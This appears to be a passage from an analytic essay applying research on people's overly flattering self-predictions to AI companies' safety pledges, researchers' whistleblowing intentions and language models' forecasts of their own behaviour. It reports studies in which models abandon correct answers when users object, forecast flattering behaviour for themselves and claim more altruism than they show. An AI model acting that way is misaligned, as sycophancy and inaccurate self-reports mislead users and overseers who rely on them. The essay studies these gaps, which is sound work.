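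Predicting what others will do might also change people's own behaviour. *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design* (Hua, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment to test whether making such predictions makes people less selfish and more honest, perhaps by reminding them of social norms.

### How strong each part of the claim is

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| People expect to behave better than their peers | Very strong. This holds even for cheating, where the errors are different. |
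| People overestimate their own generosity and helpfulness | Fairly strong for small acts in individualist cultures, but without a direct replication. |
| People overestimate their own honesty | Poorly supported. One well-replicated task shows the opposite, and another shows no error. |
| People predict others better than themselves | Fairly strong for good deeds. It fails for cheating on the sums. |
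| People predict others accurately | Weak. They can be too kind about charity and helping, and too cynical about lying and trust. |
| The effect is equally strong in all cultures | Probably false, though the evidence comes mainly from one paper. |

The most useful next study would be a preregistered repeat of the prisoner's dilemma experiment in several countries, with a few hundred people forecasting and a few hundred others playing for money. Americans would probably overestimate their own cooperation again. Their forecasts for other people are less likely to be within three points of the truth again, because peer predictions in several other experiments were wrong by 13 points or more.

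## What does it imply when AI labs, researchers and models predict their own conduct?

The students in Epley and Dunning's experiments had little to gain from predicting that they would buy a flower, except looking good to a researcher. An AI company usually has much more to gain from saying how it will behave. Its statement may be a sincere forecast, but it is also a promise to the public, an offer to competitors and a way to appeal to recruits and governments. If the company later does something else, it may have predicted its own behaviour wrongly, or it may never have expected to do what it said.

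A company is also made up of many people, who can disagree about what a pledge means. Calling a broken pledge an example of the holier-than-thou effect requires evidence that the company expected to keep it and judged other companies more accurately than itself. In the best-documented case, the evidence is mixed on whether the company expected to keep its pledge, and mostly suggests that it did not judge other companies more accurately than itself.

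### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and matched each to a stricter set of safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The blogger thezvi quotes this wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

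Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, before it reached the levels where it expected to fall short. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

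- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and had done little about AI safety.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The think tank RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

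Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy rewarded the company for not admitting it had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it activated in May 2025. It says the old policy pushed it to build them and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing".

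Even the critics see some merit in the decision. thezvi thinks that Anthropic broke a promise, but that withdrawing it openly was better than breaking it quietly later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with dropping it, but objects that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 staff presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement.

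### Why the promise didn't last

The explanation closest to Dunning's work is that Anthropic predicted its behaviour from its intentions and misjudged the pressure it would face. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Outsiders seem to have done better. Williams and Freund say they already thought a pause unlikely, and several critics say they had always expected competition to weaken the pledge. But they were writing after the event, when people who had expected the opposite had less reason to speak up.

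Anthropic says, though, that it recognised from the start that one company probably couldn't achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed. If so, it expected too much of others, which is close to the reverse of the holier-than-thou effect. There is reason to be a little wary of this account, since people who face a real request for charity also explain their response by the circumstances.

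Circumstances did change, but that explains the timing of the failure better than the failure itself. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out to Anthropic's staff that a promise to pause is only worth having if it holds when pausing is hard. The first version already included a clause about reckless rivals, so competition was not a surprise.

The third possibility is that the promise was strategic. Critics say that Anthropic used it to answer doubters, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules while governments were considering stricter ones. Thomas accepts that it played some role in recruitment. He also knows of internal discussion of something like the new policy as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. But discussing a change isn't evidence of bad faith, and the company did real work to comply with the old policy. A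 purely cynical company could also have left the promise in place and used the escape clause later.

Misjudged pressure probably explains the most, but people at Anthropic may not have shared a single expectation. Thomas says that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been consistent about the commitments from the start, while other employees described them as binding. Some staff could have sincerely believed in a pledge that was also good publicity. The evidence can't rule out that the company found it convenient not to ask how likely it was to pause.

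Unlike the daffodil study, this case also has no outcome to compare with the prediction, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it came due. Nobody knows whether the company would have paused.

### A base rate for company pledges

A forecaster judging whether a company will keep its next pledge should start with how often companies have kept earlier ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues provide a first estimate of this base rate in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government, 15 of the companies in 2023, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met.

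The average score was just over half. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%.

Now suppose that Anthropic makes a new pledge to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The same study offers at least six reference classes:

| Reference class | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies, all commitments | 53% |
| The seven companies that signed first | 69% |
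| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | 74% |
| Anthropic, all commitments | 80% |
| All 16 companies, weight security only | 17% |
| Anthropic, weight security only | 67% |

(The paper gives the weight-security average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible. Eleven companies scored nothing and none of the other five met all three indicators, so the average can't exceed 10 out of 48, or 21%.)

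Anthropic could quote 80% and a critic could quote 17%, both from real data. The type of pledge should matter a lot, because scores varied widely between commitments. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. A sensible forecast for the new pledge would therefore lie between the last two rows, probably nearer to Anthropic's own record, although that record is only two indicators out of three.

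The scores are also an imperfect measure of how often companies kept their promises. A zero may only mean that a company said nothing in public, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, almost two years ago.

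Even the right row of the table is probably too optimistic for a promise to pause, because none of the eight commitments asked a company to stop or delay a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, says that as far as he can recall, they have gone back on every promise to do something safe and expensive later, with one exception. Such promises are the right reference class, but his claim rests on memory, so a proper count would be much more useful.

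### Researchers

Individual researchers are closer to the people in the original experiments. In *Bounded research ethicality*, a 2024 survey, Amanda Lindkvist, Lina Koppel and Gustav Tinghög asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with others in their field. About 44% rated themselves better, 55% the same, and only about 1% worse.

This is the better-than-average effect again, though mild, since most chose "the same". As with other ratings of this kind, there was no behaviour to check the answers against.

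*To defy or not to defy*, a 2012 experiment on whistleblowing by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, measured behaviour as well as predictions. An experimenter told students in Amsterdam that a study of sensory deprivation had badly distressed earlier participants, then asked them to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting others for it. The students could write the statement, refuse, or report the study to a research committee. The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they and the typical student would do.

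| | Self-prediction | Peer prediction | Actual rate (149 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Students predicted their own behaviour less accurately than their peers' behaviour, as Epley and Dunning would expect. But they still expected about four times as many of their peers to report the study as actually did, so thinking about other people would not have corrected the forecast unless they also knew the actual rate.

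This bears on AI researchers who say they would speak up, or resign, if their employer did something dangerous. Most of them probably mean it, as most of the students did. The 9.4% rate doesn't carry over directly, because a student has known the experimenter for a few minutes, while an employee has colleagues, a salary and perhaps years of thought about when to leave. Those differences could raise or lower the rate.

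An employer who wants to hear about problems would do better to change the conditions for reporting them than to rely on employees' character. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows anonymous reports, lets staff choose whom to report to and promises protection from retaliation.

### Models

When someone asks a language model whether it would lie under pressure, the answer reads like a self-prediction, but it need not reflect vanity or any privileged self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such answers contain information about the particular model that gives them.

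They used nine behavioural tests and 12 models from six companies, counting three models twice because they ran them with and without extra reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. The researchers then asked for a forecast of those rates and calculated how well it matched the pattern of behaviour. The averages across all the tests were:

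| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

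The last row has an unfair advantage because it uses real test results that the model answering didn't have, but it is still the most useful row for forecasting. The fairest test of self-knowledge is to compare 0.24 with 0.28, because only the subject of the question changes. The difference could be due to chance, so asking about "you" had no detectable benefit.

Models gave more flattering forecasts when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when based on a description of the test, and 9 points lower when based on the exact questions. In a test of ability, where a high score is good, naming the model raised the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it deserves a bit less weight.

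The models' answers had the upward bias of people's self-predictions but very little of the discrimination that makes those predictions useful.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models' self-reports reflected the differences between models and found that they barely did. He gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as caution and long-windedness, then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' answers and the people's ratings was 0.09. The raters could see stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' own answers about caution did not track those differences.

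Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own habits. Training a model on its own test record improved some forecasts but also changed its behaviour, so its answers partly described the model as it was before the training. People can have a related problem, because making a prediction can change how they act.

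Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, reports a result that resembles Epley and Dunning's but doesn't compare a forecast with behaviour. The 24 models claimed to be 77.5% altruistic and acted altruistically 65.6% of the time, a gap of 12 points. The first figure comes from a questionnaire in which the models rated statements from 1 to 7. Their average was 5.65, which Andric converted to a percentage. Rating your own kindness at 5.65 out of 7 isn't the same as predicting that you will choose the generous option 77.5% of the time.

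The second number comes from 17 forced choices, such as whether to keep $100 or donate all of it, which Andric presented as advice to a friend. The gap grows with the difficulty of the choices, so easier ones would have closed it. The study also didn't include peer predictions. It gives a reason not to treat a model's description of its values as a measurement, but it can't show a holier-than-thou effect.

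### Bringing in outsiders

If forecasters go wrong by leaving out their circumstances, one remedy is to use another source for the forecast. When a model can't be tested directly, the best substitute is data on how similar models behaved. Without such data, asking how AI agents in general would behave is about as informative as asking how the model itself would, and the answer is less flattering.

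A company can do the equivalent by asking what any firm with the same investors and rivals would do. Habryka opened a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and thezvi reports that the price has fallen to about 0%. That price proves little now that the commitment is gone, but the price in 2023 would have been worth quoting beside the pledge.

Publicly graded goals address a different weakness, the lack of a record. Anthropic replaced parts of its old policy with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and promises to grade in public. It also says it will keep old versions online and try not to weaken goals merely because it can't meet them. After a few years, this could give Anthropic a base rate for how often it meets its goals. But the company both sets the goals and awards the grades, which Williams and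 Freund compare to marking its own homework. It also has less to lose, because missing a goal is less embarrassing than breaking a promise.

Neither remedy helps much against strategic speech, because outsiders can't check claims about what they can't see. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what the six evaluators publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

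That exception turned out to be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers.

Even so, readers learned that Anthropic had been less sure in its private report than in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

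OpenAI announced embedded assessors of its own in November 2026. A year earlier, it had written in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". Self-predictions need that protection. In practice, OpenAI has been more guarded. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up.

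SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. That is a strong case against treating METR as a regulator, but an evaluator with no power to stop anything can still notice when a pledge is at risk. Anthropic's employees could read early discussion of a policy like the new one in January 2025. An outsider with the same access might have seen it 13 months before the public did, though Anthropic might not have let them publish it.
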